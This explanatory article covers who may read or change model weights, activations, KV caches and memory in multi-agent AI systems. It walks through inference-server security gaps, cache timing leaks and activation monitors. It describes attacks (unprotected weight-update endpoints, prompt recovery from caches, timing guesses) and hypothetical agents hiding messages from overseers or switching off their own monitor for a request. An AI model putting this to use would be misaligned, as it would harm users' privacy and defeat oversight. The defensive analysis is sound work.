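# Who may read or change a model's weights, activations and memory in a multi-agent AI system

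## Internal state, system components and access rights

An agent system is a group of AI models that work together on a task, along with the monitors, tools, memory stores and servers that support them. The models usually exchange text, but each also computes large arrays of numbers that never become text. These numbers stay in a server's memory, some for milliseconds and some for hours, and determine what the model writes next. Other software in the system can often access them. A program that reads them may learn more than the model's answer reveals, and a program that changes them can alter the model's behaviour without changing its instructions. Deciding which programs may read or change these numbers is a problem of access control, a branch of computer security that dates back to the time-sharing machines of the 1960s and 1970s, which ran many people's programs side by side.

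### A coding assistant and its parts

*Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain et al., 2026) describes a coding assistant that works in a team's shared workspace. A user asks it to fix a bug, and the bug report links to a web page. The assistant's main model is large, and its developers have trained it to resist prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a page or file in the hope that a model will follow them. Reading long pages with a large model is expensive, so the main model delegates the reading to a cheaper model, the subagent, and then writes the patch.

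Commercial assistants already work this way with text. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), the page-fetching tool in Claude Code converts a page to simple markup, trims it if it is long, and passes it with a question to Haiku, a small, fast model that returns a summary. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, documents a similar separation for subagents in general. Each subagent works in its own context, and the parent conversation receives only the final result.

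The example also includes a monitor and a single inference server. The monitor checks both models for signs that a planted instruction has taken effect or that the models are working against the user. The inference server is a program, such as vLLM, that loads models and runs them for many requests at once. It does all the computing for the system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of agents that may, among other things, "maintain private information states". In this example, both models' private states are in the same server's memory, so their privacy depends on that server.

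### What the server holds in memory

A model's weights are the numbers that training produced. The server loads them before any request arrives, and they stay fixed while the model answers and last until someone replaces the file. A component that can read the weights can copy the model. Read access also helps with other attacks, since the methods described below for recovering private text require the weights. Even a small change to the weights affects every later answer to every user. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design for running agents in isolated compartments on personal devices, cites a finding that removing a single critical parameter can ruin a model's output. It therefore calls for protecting weights against alteration even when anyone can download them.

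An adapter is a small set of extra weights, often in the LoRA format, that the server loads on top of a model. The coding assistant might use one that tunes the main model to a company's own code. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) discusses using such add-on parameters to restrict a skill, since a developer can withhold them from people who should not have it. It lists the extra complexity of combining adapters at serving time among the drawbacks. Adapters matter for access rights because whoever chooses one can change how the model behaves without changing the base file, and a check on that file would not detect the change.

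When the web page arrives, the server cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through the subagent's layers. The temporary numbers this produces are called activations. The most important are the vectors (lists of numbers) that make up the residual stream. As Nelson Elhage explains on his blog, Made of Bugs, the model keeps one vector for each token position, and each layer computes with these vectors and updates them. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers and 1,536 numbers in each vector, for most of its experiments. In that model, a page of 1,000 tokens produces about 43 million numbers in the residual stream alone. Unless something saves these numbers, they are gone almost as soon as the next layer has used them.

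Anyone who has a model's weights and tokenizer can recover the input text from its last-layer vectors. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from an earlier result that no two different inputs produce the same sequence of these vectors, which means that the vectors carry exactly the information in the text. The paper's recovery method needs no prior knowledge of what the text said. Giving someone who holds the weights and tokenizer the right to read raw activations therefore lets them, in effect, read the page, the user's request and any password in either.

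Changing activations while a model runs is called steering. Deng and colleagues cite work in which adding a few directions to the residual stream changes how a model behaves, and their own experiment suggests that changing activations can also transfer facts. They gave one copy of a model a passage and a second copy the same passage with the answer blanked out. When they wrote the first copy's activations into the second, the missing fact transferred without any training. They knew in advance which position and layer to write to, which an intruder in a live system would have to work out.

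The KV cache lasts longer. For each token and each layer, the model computes a key k and a value v from the residual-stream vector h:

k = rot(Wₖ · norm(h)),  v = Wᵥ · norm(h)

Here norm rescales the vector, Wₖ and Wᵥ are matrices that belong to the weights, and rot encodes the token's position in the text. To write a new token, the model scores the stored keys against a query vector for the current position, turns the scores into proportions and mixes the stored values in those proportions. Baser and colleagues divide the work into prefill, when the model computes keys and values for the whole prompt, and decode, when it writes the answer token by token and appends a key and a value for each. Prefill takes more computation for longer prompts, so servers save caches, move them between machines and reuse them for later requests.

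Each KV cache entry corresponds to one input token, which makes the cache convenient to steal. The attacker in *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) has the cache and the model's weights and tries to reconstruct the user's prompt from them. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that an inference provider can reconstruct the prompt from the cache of a single layer. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that altering the cache can steer a model or bypass a policy without changing the visible prompt.

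Long-term memory is stored outside the model, for example in a folder of notes or a database that several agents search, and its contents return to a model in later sessions, usually as text. A component that can read this memory has access to information the assistant gathered on earlier tasks, possibly for other people. If a component writes a false note, it can misdirect a later session. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists memory poisoning as one of nine categories of threat. Enabling memory can also grant other access rights. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code subagent with memory enabled receives the Read, Write and Edit tools in addition to those listed in its definition.

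### The access matrix

The access matrix in Lampson's *Protection* (1971) is a compact way to record access rights. It has a row for each party that can hold rights and a column for each object that needs protection. The cell in row i and column j lists what party i may do to object j, such as "read" or "write", and an empty cell means no access. In an agent system, the rows are components (models, monitors, tools, server processes and training jobs) and the columns are the kinds of internal state.

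A cautious designer might fill in the matrix for the coding assistant as follows. "Use" means the server computes with the object on a model's behalf, but the model can neither inspect nor edit it. Lampson considered a similar arrangement for a proprietary program that a customer may call but not read. "Score" means the component receives only the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads activations or cache entries and returns a number. The training job updates the main model between sessions.

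| Component | Main model's weights | Main model's activations | Subagent's KV cache | Long-term memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | use | use | none | read, write |
| Subagent | none | none | use | none |
| Monitor | none | score | score | read |
| Inference server | read | read, write | read, write | none |
| Training job | read, write | none | none | none |

The subagent's row is nearly empty on purpose, because the subagent handles the untrusted page. The server's row is nearly full because the server does the computing, and changing the other rows would not alter that. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's standard 1975 tutorial, warns that every mechanism shared by several users is a potential path for information between them. Small edits to the table can matter a good deal. If the designer lets the subagent pass its KV cache directly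 to the main model to save time, only one "none" in the first row changes, but the main model then works from a page that it never processed itself.

Lampson attached a copy flag to each right, and a component may pass the right to another component only if the flag is set. Without the flag, nobody could stop an untested subordinate program from giving access to whoever asked. Lampson pointed out that the owner of some other object can still grant the subordinate access to that object, so the two can cooperate without the knowledge of the program in charge, for example to cheat on a test. To prevent this, Lampson proposed a further right, "augment", which a component would need before it could add anything to another component's row.

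### Scores, raw reads and lasting writes

In the monitor's row, "score" means that the monitor receives only a number computed from the activations, while "read" means access to the activations themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar arrangement called a protected subsystem, a bundle of programs and data in which only those programs can touch the data directly and everyone else must go through fixed entry points. One of their examples is a file that releases only the average of its contents. Similarly, a probe can run next to the activations and return, say, 0.93 for "this page contains a planted instruction". Someone who takes over the monitor then gets only the scores, not the user's files.

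Sharing only probe scores instead of raw activations has drawbacks. A score measures only what somebody thought to measure in advance, so an investigator with an unusual case will want the raw activations. Scores also slowly leak information. Saltzer and Schroeder note that people may be able to infer protected items through statistical tests without reading them, and a component that can request scores on inputs it chooses is well placed to try this. If the main model can see its own scores, it can use them to find out what the probe misses.

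Edits differ in how long they last. An edit to an activation directly affects one pass through the model, an edit to the KV cache affects every token the model generates from that cache, and edits to memory, adapters or weights persist until somebody notices and restores an earlier copy. Even a brief edit can have lasting effects. The model computes keys and values from its activations, so an edit to an activation in one layer also changes the keys and values that later layers store for that token. If the model then saves a resulting conclusion to long-term memory, the effect of an edit that lasted a few milliseconds persists there until somebody corrects it.

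Withdrawing an access right does not undo what a component has already done with it. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that revoking access to documents can block future reads, but nobody can recall information that a recipient already has. This applies at least as strongly to a monitor that has stored a week of raw activations.

### Access lists, least privilege and two kinds of protection

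An access control list is one column of the matrix, which the system stores with the object that column describes. The list for the subagent's KV cache would name the subagent, the monitor and the server, with the rights of each, so the cache's owner can see who has access. Storing the matrix by rows instead gives each component capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that it carries. An access control list works only if the system can identify which component is making a request. Lampson held that protection is impossible unless each party has its own address space, an isolated region of memory. A probe that runs inside the server process shares the server's memory, so the system cannot distinguish the two when it applies the list. Abdollahi and colleagues use hardware to isolate the agent's control program, the inference engine and outside applications in separate protected virtual machines.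 They tested this on a prototype board because no commercial hardware of the type was available, and it added less than 5.15% to running time. However, their design isolates the inference engine as a whole and does not separate the components inside it from one another.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program should run with only the rights its job requires. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. Actual systems fall well short of this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a weaker one would have been enough. Those results concern tools, but for internal state, least privilege would mean that a monitor whose probe uses one layer does not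 receive all 28, and that a component that needs to read activations does not get an interface that also writes them.

Security engineers also distinguish confidentiality, protection against unauthorised reading, from integrity, protection against unauthorised change. As Saltzer and Schroeder observe, a saboteur can change information without being able to see it. A defence that protects one may not protect the other. *KVMARK* (2026) describes work on both for the caches that agents pass to each other. LCGuard, a concurrent system from another team, transforms a cache before sending it so that the recipient can recover less of the private input. KVMARK itself is a watermark for detecting whether anyone has altered the cache in transit.

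### Why a monitor's access is both necessary and dangerous

The monitor in the example may need more in its row than permission to read the two models' messages, because text may not reveal everything that matters. Deng and colleagues call a model's text a lossy projection of its internal state, so anyone who receives only the text loses whatever the model did not put into words. Nguyen and colleagues describe attacks that disturb a model's reasoning or choice of tools but leave its final answer harmless, so a guard that watches only outputs detects nothing. Schroeder de Witt imagines two agents hiding messages in posts that look innocent to an overseer of their shared message board. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also names hidden coordination between agents and communication that drifts beyond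 what humans can read. These threats are mostly hypothesized rather than drawn from counts of incidents; Nguyen and colleagues generated their list with the help of an AI model and had an expert review it. Together, these sources make a fair case that a monitor confined to text has a blind spot, but how much internal access would help is an empirical question.

Each grant of access also creates an opportunity for someone else to misuse it. A monitor with raw read access holds a copy of every user's text in another form. If it can also write, perhaps so that it can halt or correct a model, an intruder who captures the monitor can tamper with the model it was supposed to protect. Any state that one component can write and another can read is a channel through which the two could coordinate, using numbers that no person would think to inspect. Lampson's *Protection* describes a version of this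 problem in the debugger, which must be able to do everything the program under test can do while protecting itself from that program's faults. One of the paper's rules lets a debugger hold "protected" access, which the program under test cannot take away. A monitor plausibly needs the same guarantee against the models it watches.

Most research on permissions for AI agents concerns tools and data rather than a model's internals. Zhou and Zhang survey the field in four areas and list source documents, drafts, credentials and operations on external services as the resources needing protection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and defines a tool invocation as a request that affects "a system outside the model inference process", a definition that excludes activations and caches. The formal model in *Taming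 Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives each agent a language model, a set of tools and a memory module, but represents only queries, tool calls, results and messages as events. Claude Code's permission rules likewise consist of a tool name and an optional restriction.

Tool calls are easier to control than reads of internal state. A tool call is a discrete event that software outside the model can stop, inspect and refuse. A read of the residual stream happens inside the server, many times for every word, with no natural point for a permission check. So in most deployments, the matrix entries for internal state probably just reflect whatever the inference server happens to allow.

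## What inference servers permit by default

vLLM is a widely used open-source inference server, and its developers publish a guide to what it leaves unprotected. Suppose it runs both models of the coding assistant. The user's request arrives through a web interface, where vLLM checks the caller's API key if the operator has set one. A scheduler puts the request into a batch with requests from other callers, and the GPU processes the whole batch at once. Before prefill, vLLM looks for an earlier request that began with the same text and reuses that part of its KV cache. A model too large for one machine runs on several, which pass activations to each other as they compute. Some operators also give prefill and decode to separate machines, so the first has to send the KV cache to the second. A plug-in may copy or change activations along the way. The server then returns the answer token by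 token.

At almost every one of these steps, some other component may be able to reach the request's state or the model's weights.

### The API key and its gaps

An API key is a secret string that callers send with each request. According to vLLM's *Security* guide, the server requires the key only at addresses that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. The same server accepts requests at many other addresses without a key, even when the operator has set one.

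| Operation | On by default? | Does the API key protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Generate text at /v1/chat/completions | yes | yes |
| Generate text at /invocations | yes | no |
| Replace the model's weights at /update_weights | yes, on servers that generate text | no |
| Load or remove an adapter while the server runs | no, needs two settings | yes |
| Run any internal engine method at /collective_rpc | no, needs development mode | no |
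| Control the engine over gRPC, a second network interface | no, needs a port setting | no |

The third row, on weight updates, matters most here. Updating weights on a live server is useful in reinforcement learning, where a training job repeatedly sends new weights to the server that generates its practice answers. In the coding assistant's access matrix, only the training job could write to the main model's weights, but under vLLM's defaults, any component that can connect to the web server's port can request a weight update.

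Adapters have more protection than the weights. To allow loading at runtime, an operator must start the server with the option --enable-lora and set the variable VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING to true. The loading address begins with /v1, so the key applies to it. vLLM's developers still call the feature insecure and advise operators to restrict it to trusted administrators, probably in part because an agent that holds the key to generate text can also use it to load an adapter. A later section covers what a malicious adapter can do.

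A language model can open network connections only through its tools. vLLM can connect a model to a demonstration tool that runs Python code the model has written. The tool is off by default, but when an operator turns it on, the code runs in a container that may be able to reach the host's network, including the unprotected services described below. vLLM's developers point out that a prompt injection could influence what code the model writes. In the coding assistant, this could give the author of a web page a route to the server's internal services, even though the subagent that read the page has almost no rights in the matrix.

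SGLang, another common open-source server, has similar operations. Its documentation lists /update_weights and /flush_cache among its native addresses, and a newer page describes three ways to give a running server new weights: from disk, from memory on the same machine, or over a network group. An example configuration in the documentation sets no API key. According to SGLang's *RL Admin Control* page, the administrative addresses of SGLang-Omni, a related server, accept any caller by default so that older setups keep working. These include the addresses that update weights. An operator can require a key that applies only to administration, so that an agent can generate text without being able to change the model. The key protects only the update command, and the operator must also secure the disk or network group that carries the weights.

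### Traffic between machines

When vLLM runs on several machines, all traffic between them is unprotected by default. This includes KV cache transfers and the activations that machines exchange when they run one model together. Much of the traffic goes through PyTorch's library for distributed computing, which sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. PyTorch's developers left out authorization for speed and intended the library for internal networks only. Someone who can read this traffic can copy a KV cache and, if they also have the model's weights, try to reconstruct the prompt, as the previous section described.

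vLLM's developers therefore tell operators to put the machines on an isolated network and to let only trusted hosts reach the internal ports. This works only if the software listens where the operator thinks it does, and several releases of vLLM did not. NVD's *CVE-2025-47277 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in vLLM 0.6.5 through 0.8.4. It affected only servers that used a particular method of KV cache transfer, PyNcclPipe, with the older V0 engine. An operator could give vLLM a private network address for the transfers, and the developers intended that only machines on that network could connect. But vLLM used the address only for outgoing connections. The PyTorch component that accepted incoming connections listened on every network interface, as its designers had intended.

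An operator who had followed the instructions could have a cache-transfer service open to the internet. NVD lists the weakness as deserialization of untrusted data, in which a program rebuilds objects from bytes sent by an outsider. At worst, this kind of weakness lets the sender run code on the receiving machine, which would expose the weights and every user's cache. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw by forcing the component to listen only on the private address. A firewall that blocked the port would have protected the older versions too, so operators have good reason not to rely on the server's own settings.

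Larger installations often use Ray, a system that distributes programs over a cluster of machines. vLLM treats the whole Ray cluster as a single trust domain, so it trusts any program that can run code there as much as the main server process. Ray's own security model is based on the same assumption. By default, vLLM also copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the other machines, and these often contain passwords and access tokens. If a team runs its training jobs, monitors and inference server on one Ray cluster, the cluster does not enforce a matrix that gives them different rights.

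A component that can write to vLLM's cache directories could also take over the server. These directories, which are separate from the KV cache, hold compiled code and similar files. vLLM loads the files without checking whether anyone has altered them, and some of the file formats can run code when loaded.

### What a gateway adds

A gateway, or reverse proxy, is a program that sits in front of the server and forwards only certain requests. vLLM's developers call this the most effective approach. The gateway can block every address that callers do not need, including /update_weights and /invocations. It can also log each caller's requests and give each component its own credentials, so that the training job may update weights but the agents may not. A gateway can therefore enforce something close to the access matrix for tool calls and other discrete requests.

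Network isolation restricts outsiders much more than components already inside the network. In an agent system, those components may include monitors, tools and training jobs, some of which process text from strangers. A gateway acts only on requests and responses, so it has no control over what the server does with the activations of two requests once they are in the same batch.

vLLM does not isolate tenants, the separate users or organizations that share one server process. It schedules their requests together and they use the same caches. Its handling of images shows how this can go wrong. A caller may attach an identifier to an image, and vLLM then uses the identifier as the image's label in the cache instead of computing one from the image itself. If two callers use the same identifier for different images, the second receives an answer based on the first caller's image. Two agents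 that both call their picture "screenshot-1" could cause this by accident. A caller who deliberately reuses someone else's identifier receives output derived from that person's image.

vLLM's developers recommend a separate instance for each tenant that needs isolation. For large models this takes a lot of GPU memory, because each instance needs its own copy of the weights. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights of Llama 3 70B take up 131.5 GB. Most operators will want tenants to share a server if they can do so safely, and the main obstacle is the shared KV cache.

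### Prefix caching and its timing leak

The keys and values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two requests that begin with the same 2,000 tokens therefore have identical cache entries for those 2,000 tokens, and the server can compute them once. This is called prefix caching. vLLM divides the text into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and gives each block a label. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the labels as a chain:

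h₀ = H(tokens of block 0),  hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that is practically unique to it. Each label depends on all the text so far, so a matching label means that everything up to the end of that block matches. The formula doesn't include who sent the request, so the server will reuse a block created by one user's request for anyone else whose text begins the same way.

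Reuse saves a noticeable amount of time. Addagada ran a 7-billion-parameter model on vLLM 0.26.0 with prompts that shared their first 2,119 tokens. The first output token took 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to process the whole prompt and 32.8 milliseconds when the shared part was in the cache. A caller who times the replies can therefore learn whether somebody else has recently sent the same text. An attacker with only ordinary permission to send requests to the same server can recover parts of another user's prompt by trying many guesses.

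vLLM's guide cites research in which the two cases were almost perfectly distinguishable, with an AUC of 0.99, when the matching text was only 8 tokens long. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cached reply looks faster than a randomly chosen uncached one, so 0.5 would be chance and 1 would be perfect separation. The figure does not describe every server. With blocks of 16 tokens, a match of 8 tokens does not fill a block and cannot produce a cache hit, so the result probably comes from a server with smaller blocks.

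Pennas and colleagues also found that the leak is stronger for longer matching text and larger models, because the server then saves more work, and weaker on faster GPUs. Heavy traffic hides it almost completely, since waiting in the queue takes longer than the computation that the cache saves. For a model with half a billion parameters, they found hardly any difference in timing between cached and uncached replies. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found a similar pattern on SGLang. Their attack, which picks out the first token of a hidden name from 467 candidates, succeeded 92.4% of the time against a 14-billion-parameter model and 6.2% of the time against one with 1.8 billion. They had set up the server to process one request at a time, which makes the timing as clear as possible for the attacker.

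Larger blocks make it much harder to reconstruct free text, since an attacker has to guess 16 tokens correctly before seeing any effect. Addagada estimates that there are about 10⁸³ possibilities. But many business prompts are forms in which only one field changes, such as an account number. An attacker who knows the form can use a single request to test whether a particular account number is in the cache, whatever the block size. That can reveal which customers a company has been dealing with.

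In an agent system, the leak bypasses the access matrix, because a tool with no right to read any KV cache can still learn about a cache's contents if it can send requests and time the answers. Two components could also use the cache to signal to each other. One would either send or withhold an agreed prompt, and the other would check whether it was cached. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about mechanisms shared by several users applies here.

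### Salting and what it costs

vLLM's defence is a salt, a secret value that a request can carry in a field called cache_salt. The server mixes it into the label of the first block. Every later label depends on the first, so the whole chain changes, and two requests can share cached blocks only if they have the same salt. Salting is optional, and a request without a salt shares its cache with all other requests that have none.

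An attacker who learns or guesses another tenant's salt can still test guesses about that tenant's prompts, so vLLM's developers advise using long random salts and a gateway that controls which salts each caller may use. The operator must also decide who shares a salt. In the coding assistant, giving each user a separate salt would protect users from each other, but not one user's components from one another. A compromised tool could still test guesses about what the user had asked the main model. To prevent this, the operator would need to give the tool a different salt.

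Pennas and colleagues report that commercial providers separate caches at different levels: OpenAI by organization, Anthropic by workspace, Microsoft's Azure by subscription, Amazon Bedrock by account and Google's Vertex AI by project. In each case, several of one customer's agents may well share a cache.

Separate caches make the server repeat work. Yan and Zhang found that partitioning or salting the cache raised the median wait for the first token by 44–46% for the 14-billion-parameter model. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, a server with isolated caches reached its limit at about 14 requests per second, while a server with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as much traffic.

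How much an operator would lose by isolating tenants depends on how similar their prompts are. In one workload built by Pennas and colleagues, users repeated their own prompts but shared little text with each other, and isolation made almost no difference. In another, users shared text only with each other, and isolation removed all reuse. Agent systems are probably closer to the second case, because many copies of the same agent begin with the same long instructions.

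CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, tries to isolate only the risky parts of the cache. It records which user created each cache block. When a second user's request matches a block, the system flags it, and from then on other users can reuse the text up to that point but not the first user's continuation. This allowed up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than fully isolating users. The system doesn't protect secrets in the first block or stop guesses that are right the first time, and these two gaps left 3–4% of the prompts in the tests unprotected.

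Mirage keeps the shared cache but disguises its timing. It counts how many different continuations a caller has tried after the same sensitive beginning. By default, it lets the first one through at normal speed. If more follow quickly, it delays the replies to match the timing of uncached ones, while the GPU goes on with other work. Ordinary public traffic ran within 1.5% of its speed on an undefended server, and the attack's success rate fell from 92.4% to 0.2%.

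Addagada proposes a third method, which adds the salt only where prompts begin to differ, so everyone can share the common instructions before that point. Based on the timings above, this would keep an estimated 93% or so of the benefit of caching for a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones. vLLM's current salt cannot do this because it always applies from the first block. For now, an operator whose prompts are truly confidential should use full salting and accept slower replies. CacheSolidarity and Mirage make more sense where an occasional correct guess would do little harm.

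### Plug-ins that expose activations

vLLM's standard interface returns text and probabilities, with no general way to read or change activations. Several research groups have built tools that add one. Their main purpose is to let probes and steering, which later sections cover, run on a production server. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, present a plug-in from IBM that can, for example, collect the activations a probe needs to detect prompt injection. vLLM-Lens is a similar plug-in from a UK government code repository, which its developers built for research on very large models. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built DMI, which copies internal values to a database. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *ORIGAMI*, treat each probe or steering method as an application that an operator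 can switch on and off while the server runs. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, offer researchers remote access to the internals of large open models that they could not run themselves.

| Tool | Can read | Can write | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Hook v1 | hidden states, attention queries and keys | activations | "small", with no figure |
| vLLM-Lens | residual stream | residual stream | about 20% when saving one layer |
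| DMI | residual stream, queries, keys, values and other intermediate results | nothing | 0.4–6.8% for batch jobs, about 6% for live serving |
| ORIGAMI | eight kinds of location in a layer, including attention scores | activations and routing values | 1.84% on average for one application, 9.7% for six together |
| NNsight | inputs, outputs and gradients of any part of the model | the same, and weights | 21–71% in batch tests by Yu and colleagues |

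The differences in speed come mostly from whether a tool works inside the server's recorded sequence of GPU operations. To save time, servers record this sequence for a pass through the model and then replay it without involving the main processor. A tool that runs its own Python code between two layers interrupts the replay. When Blum and colleagues steered a single layer with NNsight, the time per token rose by 154%, compared with 1.2% for ORIGAMI, which builds its operations into the recorded sequence. vLLM Hook originally had the same problem as NNsight, and Yu and colleagues found that it made the wait for the first token 10 to 15 times as long. Version 1, from November 2026, works inside the recorded sequence. Reading activations therefore now slows a live server so little that speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid it, except with the most demanding methods. Sparse autoencoders,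 which break activations down into a large dictionary of features, still reduced throughput by up to 29.9% in ORIGAMI's tests when they ran on five layers.

Even reading a model's internal values can change its output. Yu and colleagues compared outputs with and without each kind of capture and usually found them identical to the last bit. But when they copied queries and keys in the common 16-bit format, the output changed slightly, because the copying prevented the software from merging two operations, which changed how it rounded numbers.

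### Keeping requests apart within a batch

The GPU processes a batch as one array in which each row is a token from some request. To give a probe the right activations, a tool must identify which rows belong to which request. vLLM Hook checks the extra arguments sent with each request and copies only the rows of requests that specify capture. vLLM-Lens uses vLLM's record of where each request begins and ends in the array. ORIGAMI keeps a table with one bit for each request-application pair, and an application acts on a request's rows only if the bit for that pair is set.

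DMI's capture operation writes the values of all observed requests into a buffer on the GPU. A separate process later moves them to ordinary memory, divides them by request and labels them. Until then, the buffer holds several users' activations together.

NNsight works from a description of the whole experiment, which its developers call an intervention graph. The model's computation is a graph of operations with values flowing between them. A researcher adds operations to this graph and connects them with two kinds of link. A getter takes a value from the model into the researcher's operations, and a setter puts a result back. In the terms of the access matrix, getters are reads and setters are writes, and both are visible in the graph before anything runs. The software's rule for rejecting graphs concerns only order. A getter may not depend on a value that the model computes after the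 corresponding setter has acted, since that would create a loop.

Researchers send the graph as a file to NDIF, a service that runs many researchers' experiments on the same loaded model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues make safe sharing one of their three design requirements. This is hard to achieve because a graph can also express weight updates, and an update that stayed in the shared copy would change the results of everyone who used it later. Since a graph lists its reads and writes in advance, it would also be a natural place to check permissions. For instance, a server could accept a monitor's graphs if they contain only getters and refuse any with a setter.

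The serving plug-ins separate requests by keeping track of which rows of the batch belong to each one. Each request gets the right data as long as the plug-in's code is correct. But the plug-in runs inside the server and can reach the whole array, so a faulty or malicious one could read any row.

### Who may ask for activations

With vLLM Hook, callers specify in the request what to capture. They can also override the steering settings in the operator's configuration file, including the layers, strength and vector. vLLM-Lens also takes its instructions from the request. Neither design checks whether the caller is entitled to do this, so anyone allowed to send a request to a server with one of these plug-ins may also be able to read and steer the model's activations for that request.

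This gives callers access only to their own requests, but an application often adds text to those requests that the caller is not supposed to see, such as confidential instructions or a customer's records. A caller who receives the activations and also has the weights, which are public for many models, could recover that text with the methods described in the previous section. A gateway can prevent this by removing the extra fields from ordinary callers' requests.

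DMI's policies manage load and do not restrict access. The operator chooses which values to capture. If the server produces them faster than the hardware can move them, the default policy slows the model down until the copying catches up. An alternative policy skips capturing data from some requests, such as the most recent ones. In an overload test, this cut the slowdown from 692% to 55.8%. A safety monitor that depended on the alternative policy would miss requests at the busiest times, and an attacker who could create enough traffic might be able to choose when. Who can read the captured activations depends on the permissions of the database where DMI stores them.

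ORIGAMI comes closest to managing several components at once. It gives each application its own working memory for intermediate results, but Blum and colleagues list the lack of strict memory isolation between applications as a limitation that a production system would have to fix. An operator can switch applications on and off through the serving interface, but they describe no rule about which application may read or write which layer, or which caller may use which application. When ORIGAMI compiles an application, it checks that the code is well formed and that the requested location exists in the model. Any application that passes can write wherever its developer has specified.

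Each request can also exclude applications that are switched on, which is useful when different requests need different tools. But if one of the applications is a monitor, whoever writes the request's settings can turn it off for that request. In the coding assistant, the agent program that calls the server could exempt itself from monitoring unless a gateway set the exclusions instead.

Steering and prefix caching can also interfere with each other. Edits to activations carry over into the KV cache, so a second request that reused a steered prompt's blocks would be affected even if nobody had asked to steer it. ORIGAMI does not yet support requests that share a cached prefix but use different applications, so an operator who wants to steer only some users would need to keep the caches of steered and unsteered users separate, for example with different salts.

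All of this assumes that the operator knows which plug-ins are running. vLLM loads plug-ins that add new web addresses only if the operator lists them by name. But it loads every installed general plug-in unless the operator restricts the list, and general plug-ins run in every worker process, alongside the model. On a server with default settings, anyone who can install a Python package in the server's environment can therefore run code with access to the activations of every request.

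## Monitors that read another model's activations

The main reason to let a component read a model's activations is to monitor that model. Collecting activations with the plug-ins described above slows a server very little. Some monitors do one small calculation per token, while others run a second language model, and the two kinds need very different amounts of access. Each monitor in this section reads the activations of one model, and the next section covers probes that compare several agents.

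### What a probe computes

Let h be the residual-stream vector for one token at a chosen layer. A linear probe computes

s = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by its own weight in the vector w, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns this total into a score between 0 and 1. To build a probe that detects planted instructions, a developer runs the model on pages with and without them and saves the activations. The developer then fits w and b so that the scores separate the two groups, without changing the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that a few hundred labelled examples are enough.

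Each activation vector in Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, has 5,376 numbers, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 11,000 operations per token. A forward pass, the computation that produces one token, takes about two operations per parameter. Google's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists 60 layers and about 31 billion parameters, so a forward pass takes roughly 62 billion operations, nearly six million times as many as the probe. Probing all 60 layers would still take only about 650,000 operations per token. An operator can therefore run probes on every token of every request, whereas checking everything with a second model of the same size would double the computing bill.

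### Google's probes for Gemini

A probe scores each token, but the monitor has to make one decision about the whole prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that how a monitor combines the scores matters a great deal. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has since used their findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

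They trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on long prompts in which a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about one nine-thousandth of that average, so the probe misses it. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the combined weight of the harmless tokens still outweighed the request.

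| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest single-token scores | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens catches every long attack, but in a very long prompt some harmless token nearly always scores high by chance. Kramár and colleagues chose the probe in the fourth row, which computes an attention-weighted average within a sliding window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest result. It does almost as well as the probe trained on long prompts, without needing that training.

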